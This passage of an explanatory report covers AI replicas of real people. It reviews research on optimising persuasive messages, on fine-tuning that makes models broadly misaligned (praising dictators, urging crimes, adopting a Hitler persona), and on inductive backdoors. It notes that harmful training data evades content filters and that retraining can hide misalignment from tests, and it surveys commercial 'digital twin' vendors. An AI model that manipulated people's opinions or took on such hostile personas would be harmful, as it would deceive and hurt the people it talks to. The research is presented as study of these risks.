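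Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested this kind of selection on real people, though without replicas. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. In new conversations, a model drafted 12 or 20 replies at each turn, and the software sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This increased the effect on opinions by 2.32 points for open models and 0.63 points for commercial ones. The researchers suggest that the commercial models' drafts may have been too similar to one another, which would mean a small spread in the formula.

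Selection also reduced the share of accurate claims from the open models by 2.2 percentage points. In a separate test, telling a model to make up information did not make it more persuasive, so the false claims were probably a side effect of the selection rather than the reason it worked. An operator who selects messages only for their effect could therefore deceive people without intending to.

### The missing experiment

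No published experiment appears to have tested the central claim of the manipulation argument, which would mean trying messages on replicas, sending the best ones to the originals, and measuring whether they worked better than other messages. Han and colleagues predicted ratings that smokers had already given, and Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used a predictor trained on data from other people.

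A good experiment would randomly assign people to three groups. People in the first group would each receive the message that worked best on their own replica, those in the second the message that worked best on someone else's replica, and those in the third the message that had worked best on strangers. The first two groups' messages would both benefit from the language model's general ability to predict what persuades people, so any difference between their effects would come from the personal data. The researchers would measure people's opinions or behaviour afterwards rather than ask how persuasive the message seemed.

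Such a study might have to be very large. Suppose people's opinions afterwards differ by about 20 points from what their earlier opinions would predict. The researchers would then need about 17,000 people in each of two groups, all with replicas, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 points between the groups. For a difference of 2.5 points, they would need about 1,000 in each. An experiment on a few hundred people could rule out a large effect but would probably miss a small one.

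### Small gains, access and trust

A small gain can still matter when an operator contacts millions of people. If replicas helped a campaign change the votes of an additional 0.1% of 5 million recipients, it would gain 5,000 votes, enough to decide a close election. Simchon and colleagues make a similar argument, estimating that matching the style of their advertisements to people's personalities would persuade 2,490 more people out of every 100,000. However, they count someone as persuaded if her rating of the advertisement passes the middle of the scale, which is much easier to achieve than a changed vote.

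Effects on opinion also fade. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues surveyed participants again 5 to 10 months later, the effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A campaign could avoid much of this loss by sending its messages shortly before the vote, and a fraudster only needs the victim to stay persuaded until she transfers the money.

For a campaign, reaching people may matter more than predicting their reactions. If a message moves opinions by 5 points on average and replicas add 0.6, the campaign could get the same total effect by sending the original message to 12% more people. Simon argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Participants in the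 2026 experiments were paid and typically talked for 14 minutes, but few voters would talk to a campaign's chatbot for that long.

Trust may matter more than prediction when the target is a single person. The persuaders in those experiments were strangers to their targets, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. A fraudster who wants a woman's savings might therefore gain more from a replica of her son, which could write to her in his name, than from a replica of her.

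The data used to build a replica may also be more dangerous than the replica. Someone with a woman's private emails can search them for debts, illnesses and family quarrels, and use what he finds without simulating her. Deleting the replica would not protect her if he kept the emails.

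## Fine-tuning experiments on whether harmful dispositions are copied, weakened or amplified

Private emails can record contempt, lies and prejudice as well as debts and illnesses. A replica made from them might treat people as badly as their author does, or worse. Take a manager who is courteous to customers and contemptuous towards junior staff. A replica of him could turn out in one of four ways:

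- It copies the trait, and is as contemptuous towards junior staff as he is.
- It weakens the trait, and is merely short with them.
- It amplifies the trait, and insults them.
- It replaces him with a stereotype of an unpleasant boss, who is rude to customers too and has prejudices the manager doesn't share.

With enough replicas, a researcher could tell these outcomes apart by plotting each replica's hostility against that of the person it imitates. Points close to a line with a slope of 1 would mean that replicas copy the trait. A flatter line would mean that they weaken it, and a steeper one that they amplify it. If the points were scattered with no trend, the replicas' hostility would have some other source.

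Fine-tuning itself may make a replica hostile. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that after fine-tuning on Dolly, a general collection of instructions and answers, GPT-4o-mini threatened to kill someone for voting. The model had not behaved like this before. A replica's hostility is therefore weak evidence that the person it imitates is hostile.

### How a few examples suggest a whole character

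Most of the relevant evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow examples makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. It gave harmful answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. The code had hardly changed, so the effect probably depended on what the code implied about the person who wrote it.

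Anthropic's *The persona selection model* offers an explanation. A language model first learns to continue text by many kinds of people and fictional characters. Later training makes one character, the helpful assistant, the usual speaker. Any further training example is then evidence about what sort of character is speaking. A competent and honest assistant is unlikely to write code with hidden flaws, but a malicious or sarcastic one might, so training on such code makes the model answer more like a malicious or sarcastic character on every subject. Anthropic is confident that this is part of how assistants work, but less sure how much of their behaviour it explains.

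Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, describe the same idea in terms of probability:

p(character | examples) ∝ p(examples | character) × p(character)

The first term on the right is how well a character explains the examples, and the second is how familiar the character is from earlier training. In one experiment, the team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples of bird names that people used in the 19th century but not today. The model then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, for instance by saying that the United States had 38 states. A modern speaker who used old names only for birds would have explained the examples equally well, but the earlier training data contained many 19th-century speakers and probably no modern speakers like that.

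The same arithmetic might apply to the manager. Suppose the model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that a writer is generally pleasant rather than sour, and a sour person is 1.5 times as likely as a pleasant one to write each of the manager's emails to junior staff. If the emails count as independent evidence, 12 of them bring the odds to 1.3 to 1 in favour of a generally sour character, and 20 bring them to 34 to 1. A man who is sour only towards junior staff would explain the emails just as well, but he is a less familiar type. Also training on the manager's polite emails to customers would give the model evidence against general sourness. A replica built from only part of an archive may therefore be a stereotype even if every email is genuine.

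This explanation is a simplification, since fine-tuning doesn't explicitly compare characters. Betley and colleagues also proposed it after seeing their results, and say they can't use it to predict what effect a new set of examples will have.

### Harmless facts about Hitler

In one case of persona inference, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 question-and-answer pairs containing facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. Each fact was harmless and could have applied to many other people. The fine-tuned model answered as Hitler would and gave harmful answers on a broad range of subjects.

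The hatred came from what GPT-4.1 had learned about Hitler in its earlier training. The 90 facts contained none of it, but together they were enough to identify him. Someone making a replica of a notorious public figure therefore can't expect to keep out the figure's worst traits by deleting offensive passages from the fine-tuning data. The model may also add traits that the person has only by reputation, because its earlier training included rumours and parodies as well as accurate accounts.

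The model has no such ready-made character for a private person, and ninety facts about her music and dogs don't identify anyone in particular. So although the experiment shows that a model can add a great deal that isn't in its fine-tuning examples, it doesn't show that fine-tuning could recover her hidden dispositions.

### Economics answers that changed a model's politics

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) used examples more like an ordinary person's opinions. They had Claude Opus 4 answer 200 economics questions in dry academic prose, once with a free-market slant and once with a left-wing slant. The answers mentioned no parties or politicians and passed OpenAI's moderation check. The team fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set.

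A language model rated the copies' politics on unrelated subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning on the right-wing economics answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right by 0.19 on average, and fine-tuning on the left-wing ones moved it to the left by 0.17. Fine-tuning on fifty answers to workplace questions, written in the style of a human resources consultant concerned with diversity, moved it to the left by 0.15.

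The team also rated how extreme the models' answers were on two sets of 85 provocative questions, with 0 meaning no extreme content.

| Training data | Extreme right-wing content | Extreme left-wing content |
|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-4.1 as released) | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-wing economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Left-wing economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| False advice on food safety | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The model with right-wing training became more extreme in both directions, so a shift to the right can't explain its higher score for left-wing content. Perhaps the training also made the model more likely to go along with leading questions in a confident academic voice. But not all of the extreme answers came from leading questions. Graham and colleagues report in a poster that one of their models gave extreme answers to a benign prompt 28% of the time.

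The team also put five of the training examples in the prompt of the unchanged model. This reproduced most of the shift on economics but much less on other subjects, and produced nothing as extreme. An in-context replica may therefore be less prone to this problem than a fine-tuned one. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the fine-tuned models had learned from 200 examples, and a replica's prompt can hold far more than five.

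Graham and colleagues call the difference between fine-tuning and prompting "amplification". This doesn't mean that the model exaggerated a real person's views, because no real economist wrote the answers. People who favour free markets tend to be further right on other subjects, so the team would have had to compare the model with such people to identify exaggeration. Exaggeration is still plausible, because the Stanford replicas exaggerated how closely attitudes follow ideology.

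The size of the effect also depends on the model and the test. With Gemma 3, a smaller open model, the average shifts were only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. On a set of real survey questions, GPT-4.1's partisan score moved from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-wing training and to 0.07 after left-wing training. Still, an adapter trained on an accountant's work emails could produce political opinions that she has never held.

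### Looking for the character inside the model

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) provides more direct evidence that fine-tuning can strengthen a character the model already contains. Researchers at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on thousands of examples of bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. The resulting models also gave harmful answers on other subjects. One trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to make money quickly.

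The team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to see what had changed. One feature was more active in every misaligned model they examined. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better.

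Wang and colleagues' results with human writing are the most relevant to replicas, since their main experiments used model-generated bad advice. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on code, maths solutions and answers written by people, including wrong or insecure ones, the toxic persona feature was barely active. Fewer than 1% of its answers were misaligned, excluding versions of the model that had become incoherent. This suggests that ordinary human mistakes don't make a model malicious. But none of the texts was a cruel person's correspondence, and Wang and colleagues say that more clearly malicious human writing might still have this effect.

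Nadaf found a similar structure in Qwen2.5-14B, a much smaller open model, before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same reply twice, once after describing the speaker as reckless and once after describing the speaker as cautious. The difference in the model's internal activity between the two cases was similar across four unrelated subjects. Removing this shared pattern throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing a random pattern of the same size made no difference. Adding the shared pattern to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

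In Nadaf's experiments, spreading a fixed number of bad examples over four subjects also caused more misalignment than the controls could explain. If the same holds for personal text, a replica of a man who is contemptuous about work, football and his relatives may behave worse than a replica of a man who makes as many contemptuous remarks about a single rival. The theory fits less well with Nadaf's own test of the insecure code, in which the model misbehaved at least as often with an educational explanation as without one. All these results come from one model.

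Harmful training can also make a model worse at playing characters in general. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had models answer a questionnaire about moral values as 100 invented people. GPT-4o chose the highest or lowest rating 19% of the time before fine-tuning on insecure code and 73% of the time afterward. The invented people's answers to repeated questions also became less consistent.

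Costa and Vicente interpret this as a partial collapse of the model's ability to represent different people. However, fine-tuning on secure code also raised the share of extreme ratings, to 48%, and caused much of the inconsistency. The effect of harmful training was clearer on a personality questionnaire, where extreme answers rose from 30% to 60% after fine-tuning on insecure code but fell to 27% after secure code. Hostile training data could therefore make a replica of a complicated person into a crude character. But the researchers trained on code and then described the characters in a prompt, so they didn't test whether a person's own hostile writing has the same effect.

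### Copying someone's false beliefs

An accurate replica of a person has to repeat that person's false beliefs, such as that the moon landings were faked. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowingly Wrong* that training a model to state falsehoods can make it misaligned even when the falsehoods are harmless. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sports. For maths, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% after training on slightly wrong answers to over 60% after training on the most wrong ones.

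The team measured what they call the model's belief in two ways. They used the probability the model assigned to the true answer in a multiple-choice question, and a probe, a simple program that estimates from the model's internal activity whether it represents a statement as true. The lower the model's belief in the answers before training, the more misaligned it became afterwards.

In a second experiment, the team changed 12 facts about current events, one at a time. They produced one set of training examples by instructing the model to assert the false version. A second set described a coherent world in which the false version was true and had consequences. The second set caused less misalignment than the first for 11 of the 12 facts, apparently because the model came to represent the false version as true. Content filters flagged almost nothing in either set.

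A conspiracy theorist may sincerely believe what she says, but an adapter trained only on her conclusions might make the model assert things it still represents as false. In the experiments on wrong answers, training increased internal signs of dishonesty and of a willingness to manipulate people, so her replica could become dishonest about other things too. Including her reasons and the rest of her world view in the training data might help, as the coherent stories did.

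These experiments didn't try to copy a person, so applying their results to replicas is only an inference. The training set also consisted entirely of falsehoods, whereas most of what a conspiracy theorist writes may be true or unrelated to the conspiracy. An in-context replica should be less exposed to this risk because its weights don't change.

### Evidence that replicas soften people

Safety training makes a model reluctant to behave badly, even in a role. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models could play 800 fictional characters. Another language model scored each performance, deducting points for anything out of character. The average score fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains. Most of the fall came between good characters with flaws (3.14) and selfish ones (2.71), so the models had trouble playing ordinary selfish characters as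 well as villains.

The models did especially badly with deceitful and manipulative characters, and often made them openly aggressive instead. A replica of a quiet manipulator might likewise shout when the real man would flatter. This would weaken the trait that makes him dangerous and add one he doesn't have, so a woman who rehearsed a difficult conversation with the replica would be preparing for open aggression rather than manipulation.

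Replicas can also lack the more ordinary failings of the people they copy. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested replicas of the Twin-2K-500 panel for omission bias, the tendency to prefer harm from doing nothing to a smaller harm from acting. About 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine in the scenario they used, but 0.2% to 9.4% of replicas did, across the five models whose rates they report. This is another example of the excess rationality that Peng and colleagues found, and it suggests that a replica may give more sensible advice than the person it copies.

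A character can also fade over a long conversation. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters in conversations of more than 100 exchanges. The models' personality scores moved away from the characters' scores and towards the models' own scores without a role. At first, the models complied with more harmful requests in character than without a role, but this difference shrank as the conversations went on. The characters faded more when users asked for practical help, such as recipes or travel plans, than when users asked about the character.

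A replica that is cruel at first may therefore become quite pleasant within hours. But the models played these characters from short descriptions. A long interview transcript might keep a character more stable, and an adapter might work better still because it changes the model's weights.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how closely the model is keeping to its usual role as an assistant. In one long conversation, a model drifted away from that role and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. A replica of a real person is meant to leave the assistant role, so it may lose some of the protection that role provides.

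### Private people and the gaps in their data

The builder of a replica usually has little direct evidence of a private person's worst behaviour. People who bully their families, for example, may not write about it to colleagues. The model has to fill these gaps from what it has learned about similar people.

Li, Peris and colleagues (2023), in *The steerability of large language models toward data-driven personas*, used the survey answers of 18,339 Americans to place people with similar opinions close together on a kind of map. They then trained a small network to make a language model answer from any point on it. In one group on the map, 72% said that easy legal access to guns contributes "not too much" to gun violence. "Not too much" would be a good guess for a member who hadn't answered the question, but it would be wrong for more than a quarter of the group.

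Language models also infer some of a person's traits from others. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave several models 816 people's answers to a 20-item personality questionnaire and had them predict each person's answers to nine other questionnaires. The predictions captured which traits go together but exaggerated how strongly. Gemini 2.5's correlations were about 1.4 times as strong as the real ones, so a correlation of 0.30 among people became roughly 0.43 in the simulation.

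As with the Stanford replicas, some of this exaggeration probably comes from the models making a best guess for each person. Liu and colleagues also found that the models that exaggerated the links most were the best at predicting people's scores. A builder who chooses a model only for its accuracy may therefore choose the one that stereotypes most.

None of the nine questionnaires measured a harmful trait. But *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity* (2025) reports that when researchers prompted three models to take on personality traits, the models' prejudice and toxicity varied with those traits much as they do in people. A replica of a blunt woman might therefore become cruel just because bluntness and cruelty sometimes go together.

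Replicas are also likely to make the opposite mistake and miss real cruelty. If one in 20 people who write as bluntly as she does is cruel, a replica that always gave the most likely behaviour would miss that person, much as the Stanford replicas missed the few people who would approve of the policeman's blow. If the model exaggerates the link between bluntness and cruelty, it will also portray some of the kind people as cruel. High average accuracy would hide both errors, so a replica is a poor tool for finding out whether someone is dangerous.

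### The comparison with real people is missing

No published study appears to have compared harmful traits in real people with the same traits in their replicas, so it is unknown whether replicas usually copy, weaken or amplify them. The fine-tuning experiments show that amplification and stereotyping can happen, but not how often they would happen when a model is fine-tuned on a real person's emails.

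The Columbia mega-study is perhaps the closest to a test of whether replicas copy harmful dispositions. One of the outcomes Peng and colleagues compared was people's intention to share misinformation. But someone can share a false story without meaning any harm, and the main replicas used prompts rather than fine-tuning on each person's writing.

A direct test would need people who differ widely in hostility or dishonesty. Because few people describe themselves as cruel, researchers should also observe behaviour, for example in a game in which players can earn more by lying. They could then make a prompted and a fine-tuned replica of each person from the same material and compare both with the original. Replicas of mild-mannered people would show how much hostility fine-tuning itself adds. Researchers should count refusals separately, because a refusal doesn't show that a replica is kinder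 than its original.

### Remedies and what they cost in fidelity

The Hitler facts and the economics answers contained nothing offensive, so deleting offensive passages would not have worked as a precaution. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that two automatic filters flagged at most 2.2% of their false-fact examples, although the same filters caught most of the openly harmful medical and financial advice. Deletion also removes evidence about the person: if the manager's insults were cut from his emails, he might appear to get on well with everyone.

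Retraining on surprisingly few benign examples can reverse most of a model's misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o that insecure code had made misaligned and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which almost eliminated the misaligned answers. Good health advice worked nearly as well, although it had nothing to do with code. Retraining a replica on other people's benign examples, however, would probably dilute the style of the person it copies. Using only that person's kindest messages would keep the style but make the person seem kinder than they are.

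The improvement may also be partly superficial. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues cite work by Dubiński and colleagues in which benign retraining hid misalignment from general tests, but the misalignment returned when prompts resembled the original training data. A replica gets such prompts all the time, because people write to it much as they wrote to the real person. A builder should therefore test a repaired replica on messages like those in the archive as well as on standard safety questions.

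Mixing in benign data from the start only partly reduces the shift. When Graham and colleagues added an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, the left-wing economics model kept about half of its shift and still leaned left in all ten categories, while the right-wing model kept a clear shift in only two. Using this method on a replica would mean that half of its training examples came from someone other than the person it is meant to copy.

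Removing the harmful pattern during training has the clearest drawback. Nadaf's method eliminated the broad misalignment, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour it was being trained on. If that behaviour were a person's sarcasm, the replica would not learn it. Nadaf also tried three ways of editing the weights after training, and all three left the disposition in place. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) proposes a gentler method, which penalises internal activity that a probe classifies as toxic during training. A replica trained this way might learn an abusive man's opinions without his abusive manner, although for some people the two are hard to separate.

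*The Assistant Axis* limits how far a model's activity can move from its usual assistant role, which reduced the harmful drift in the paper's example. A tight limit would presumably make every replica more like the same polite assistant.

Inoculation prompting may preserve fidelity best. It changes the prompts in the training data to ask explicitly for the bad behaviour. According to *The persona selection model*, a model that learns from insecure code with such prompts doesn't become broadly misaligned, because writing the code is now a sign of obedience rather than malice. Anthropic compares this to the difference between learning to bully and learning to play a bully in a school play. A builder could similarly label every training example as a reply that the manager would write. The model might then be contemptuous only when asked to reply as the manager.

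But inoculation would protect only people who use the model for purposes other than talking to the replica. Anyone talking to the replica would still face the manager's contempt, or an exaggerated version of it. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also note that nobody has tested whether inoculation works when the misalignment comes from false statements, so it may not help with the conspiracy theorist.

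## Replicas in use in market research, politics and social science

Most organisations that pay for replicas want survey answers without running a survey. A customer chooses a group of people, types in a question and gets simulated answers within hours. Some vendors copy real individuals, while others simulate a population without modelling any specific person. Vendors of both kinds use the name "digital twins", so buyers can't tell from the name which kind they are getting.

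### Simile and the CVS replicas

Simile grew out of Park's research at Stanford. In July 2026 it raised $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion, less than six months after raising $100 million. The Star's *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, lists the pharmacy chain CVS Health, the consulting firm Deloitte and the financial app Wealthfront among Simile's customers. Like the Stanford study, Simile started with two-hour interviews of about 1,000 people. It has since added data from a few million people through the polling company Gallup and other partners. Its prices depend partly on how many replicas a customer uses, and some customers use millions.

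CVS Health used 400,000 replicas to look for ways to get patients to fill their prescriptions and finish their medicine. The company describes the replicas as modelled on real individuals, not averages. A company white paper reports 2.9 million "consented responses" from more than 400,000 participants, covering more than 200 scenarios. According to Fierce Healthcare's *A look at how CVS is leaning on 'agentic twins'*, the company conducts a moderated interview with participants, and its developers test messages and services on the replicas.

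These totals average about seven responses per person. If each response answers one question, that is far fewer than the 500 answers behind each Columbia replica. Seven well-chosen answers can be enough, as in the Chicago experiment on purchases, but the researchers there had 500 to choose from.

The phrase "consented responses" could mean that people agreed to be copied or only that they agreed to be surveyed. The white paper also describes forecasting the behaviour of colleagues, analysts and competitors. Competitors are unlikely to agree to an interview for this purpose, so simulations of them presumably rely on other records.

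Simile's head of product told the New York Times that its responses are 85% to 99% accurate, depending on the scenario and the population. A CVS vice-president gave a range of 85% to 95% for simulations compared with traditional research studies (IT Brew, *How CVS Health is dabbling in digital twin technology*, 2026). Comparisons with traditional studies normally test the group's results, not the individual replicas.

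Such percentages also depend on how accuracy is calculated. Suppose accuracy is 100 minus the gap, in percentage points, between the simulated and real results. If the real results of a set of yes-or-no questions are spread evenly between 20% and 80%, a program that always answers "50%" will be off by 15 points on average, so it will score 85% even though it simulates no one.

The accuracy figures are Simile's own, as Dina (2026) notes in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*. CVS is not impartial either, because its venture capital arm has invested in Simile. Gallup may provide an outside check. Marlar and Ritter write in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* that Gallup is independently validating simulated responses, though as Simile's partner.

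Simile also sells rehearsals for earnings calls, in which financial analysts question a company's executives. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Park claims that the model correctly forecast eight out of ten analyst questions for one call. Analysts ask many of the same questions every quarter, so it would be useful to compare the model's forecast with a list written by the company's own investor relations staff.

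### Aaru, StatSocial and simulated populations

Aaru, a New York company valued at nearly $1 billion, sells synthetic samples. Huxiu's *AI开始预测人类* (2026), a Chinese article on the industry, contrasts Simile, which tries to copy individuals closely, with Aaru, which uses public and licensed data to build simulated groups quickly. Aaru doesn't need to interview anyone, so the people whose data it uses may not know.

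Huxiu names McDonald's and the accounting firm EY as customers of Aaru. For EY, Aaru reportedly repeated a complex survey in one day, with results very close to the original. But a model that reproduces an existing survey may not be able to forecast a new one, and Huxiu cites Aaru's mistaken forecast of the 2024 US presidential election as an example. One election is a small test, and many ordinary polls have also wrongly predicted close races. Still, elections are among the few chances outsiders have to compare a vendor's forecast with what people did.

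Simulated results can also reach the public as if they came from a poll. New Statesman (2026) recounts how the news site Axios reported in March that most people trust their doctors and nurses. This may well be true, but the article did not mention at first that the finding came from an Aaru simulation, so readers could not have known that nobody had been surveyed.

StatSocial sells "anonymized digital twins" based on the behaviour, interests and demographics of more than 150 million American adults. StatSocial's *The proof behind the panel* reports an average error of 3.3 points against published benchmarks. It also reports that the twins gave Donald Trump 49.2% and Kamala Harris 49.1%, both within 0.7 points of the actual result. The race was so close that predicting 49.15% for each candidate would have been about as accurate. Since the twins come from records of behaviour, many of the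 people they represent may never have answered a question for StatSocial.

### YouGov's twins of its panel members

The polling company YouGov already has a large panel of people who answer surveys in return for points. YouGov (2026) argues that its digital twins are better than competitors' because they draw on verifiable data about real people, which it updates continuously. Replicas built from interviews go out of date, but these updates would keep the twins current.

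YouGov's product Parallax gives customers instant answers from twins and offers to check those answers with live panel members within 30 minutes. This check could be more useful than an average accuracy figure, because customers learn whether the twins answered their question correctly. But unless YouGov publishes the comparisons, including the bad ones, outsiders can't tell how often the twins are wrong or on which subjects.

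It is also unclear whether panel members have agreed to be copied. Those who join to earn points for surveys have a financial interest, since they aren't paid for questions that their replicas answer instead.

### The Pew test and the size of the errors

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published a test of simulated polls in September 2026. Its researchers prompted different language models with profiles of people and compared the results with those of high-quality polls. They included questions about current events and factual knowledge. Smith reports that the simulated polls estimated the public mood poorly, and did worse for some groups than for others.

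*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the simulations also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Both errors may arise because simulated people tend to give the most likely answer for their group. If 55% of one group and 45% of another support a policy, and every simulated person answers this way, support will be 100% in the first group and zero in the second. This widens the gap from 10 points to 100 and removes the minority view in each group. Real systems use more information about each person, so they exaggerate less than this, but they can err in the same direction.

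Pew Research Center has decided not to use AI "to create or model synthetic public opinion" (Deane, 2026, *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*).

*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, reports that a similar system, THESEUS, came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would support for Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. Pollsters ask the first two questions constantly, so a model can learn roughly what the answers are, and few customers would need to pay for simulated ones.

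Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 points to 6.7. In a random sample of real people who are evenly split on a question, the same increase would reduce the typical sampling error from about 2.2 points to 0.7. A larger sample averages out individual quirks, but it doesn't correct a model's mistakes about people in general, because those appear in every replica. Vendors that charge by panel size may therefore be charging for precision that a larger panel doesn't provide, although it does let customers look at smaller groups.

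The three researchers work with Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so gains if customers distrust simulations. For another Verasight test, *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, Morris and Leff invited other pollsters and market researchers to submit the questions, which gave Verasight less room to pick ones that simulations would get wrong. They put the questions to 2,000 American adults and to a matched synthetic sample. The synthetic sample failed to reproduce the adults' answers on political and non-political subjects alike.

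### When a party may use a simulated focus group

A focus group usually brings together six to ten people to discuss a subject while researchers watch. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons a political party might hold one. The party may want to learn how voters make sense of an issue together, including which arguments they take up from each other, or it may only want to choose between messages or strategies.

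Novelli and colleagues would always require real people for studying how voters think together, even when little depends on the result. Simulated participants tend to agree with each other, drift from their assigned characters and leave out minority views. In one study Novelli and colleagues cite, models playing opposing political camps kept to the base model's norms instead of arguing like real partisans. A replica might reproduce a voter's general opinions and still fail to predict how she would respond to a charismatic moderator.

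For choosing between messages, the paper accepts simulation but asks for better evidence as mistakes become more costly.

| What depends on the result | Example | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Internal learning only | Shortening a list of slogans | Invented personas, or simulations based on participants' data |
| Limited choices that the party can reverse | Scheduling, or drafting answers to common questions | Simulations based on participants' data, ideally corrected with real people's answers |
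| Choices with wide or costly effects | Paid advertising and targeting | Simulations corrected with real people's answers, then live groups or experiments before launch |

Replicas of individuals and synthetic populations are at the same level in this scheme. The Columbia results support treating them alike, since 500 answers per person made the replicas hardly more accurate on new questions. But the scheme ranks methods by the data they use and does not require a record of correct predictions, so a party could follow the rules for the middle level with a simulation that had been wrong every time.

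Novelli and colleagues illustrate the scheme with an imaginary campaign that has three messages. The simulation ranks message A first and B second, and the party drops C because it arouses little interest. In live groups, however, B gets the strongest response, and voters have doubts about A that the simulated groups didn't raise. The party then simulates an opponent's attacks on B, rewrites the message and tests the new version on a final live group. If the party had also dropped B after the simulation, it would never have discovered that the simulation had underrated it.

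The paper also warns that a faction could rerun a simulation until it supports the policy the faction wanted anyway. Suppose each run has a 10% chance of favouring a weak policy. Over 20 runs, the chance that at least one will do so is 88%:

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88

Human focus groups have the same weakness, but holding 20 takes much longer and is harder to hide. Novelli and colleagues suggest that parties document each simulation and have different teams commission and interpret it. A record of every run would be especially useful for addressing this weakness.

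Novelli and colleagues also worry that strategists will lose the ability to run and interpret real focus groups. People said similar things about calculators, but they answer that recognising polite agreement or a meaningful silence takes continual practice and can't be relearned in the middle of an election. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about parties that have hardly begun to use the technology. They also concede that a party with no tradition of running focus groups might gain from a cheap substitute.

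Finally, they would ban some uses no matter how accurate the simulation is. They say a party should not simulate another party's voters to design attacks on that party, or use simulated voters to discourage groups from voting or to refine disinformation.

### Use in election campaigns

There is little public evidence about whether campaigns used simulated voters before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. In August, Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who has studied campaign technology since 1996, said in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) that she wouldn't be surprised if a couple of important Senate campaigns experimented with simulated voters. She expected them to be the next cutting-edge tool in the 2028 presidential election. She was making an informed guess, not reporting actual use. Campaigns would have little reason to announce that they used simulated voters, since voters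 might resent a candidate who consulted a program about them.

During a British general election campaign, the research company Ipsos showed local candidates' statements to AI personas, which were invented characters, not copies of real voters. Ipsos' *Marginal Moments* reports that four out of five personas then preferred a candidate from a party they had not preferred before. Real voters are not so easily swayed. Ipsos cautions that the personas can't fully replicate how people make decisions, and sees them as most useful for early creative work.

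### The case for simulated respondents

The main attraction of simulated focus groups is speed. Real ones can take weeks to organise, and by then a campaign may have moved on to another issue. Researchers can also repeat a simulated discussion and change one thing at a time, such as the moderator's style or the presence of a domineering participant. This is impossible with real people, because they remember the first discussion.

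Researchers can also test harmful material without exposing anyone to it. A charity writing about suicide, for example, could show drafts to replicas before a vulnerable person reads them. If the replicas respond badly, the charity loses little by discarding the draft. A good response is weaker evidence than a bad one, because replicas tend to give more sensible responses than the people they copy. The charity would still need advice from clinicians and people with experience of the subject before publishing.

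Defenders can also point out that surveys and focus groups have their own problems. Focus groups attract people with time to spare, and some join mainly for the money. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* describes bogus respondents and people who use AI to fake survey answers in large numbers. So the right comparison for a simulated poll may be a cheap online survey, not an ideal one. But a vendor that builds replicas from a poor online panel will copy the panel's bogus answers.

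NORC's *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents* argues for continuing to collect high-quality data from people. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, runs surveys and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument doesn't depend on that interest, because vendors need people's answers to build replicas and those answers go out of date.

Replicas could also supplement a survey instead of replacing it. Suppose a researcher has replicas of a whole panel and puts a new question to all of them, and to a random selection of the real people. She can then use the real answers to correct the simulated average:

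corrected average = average of all the replicas' answers + average of (person's answer − her replica's answer)

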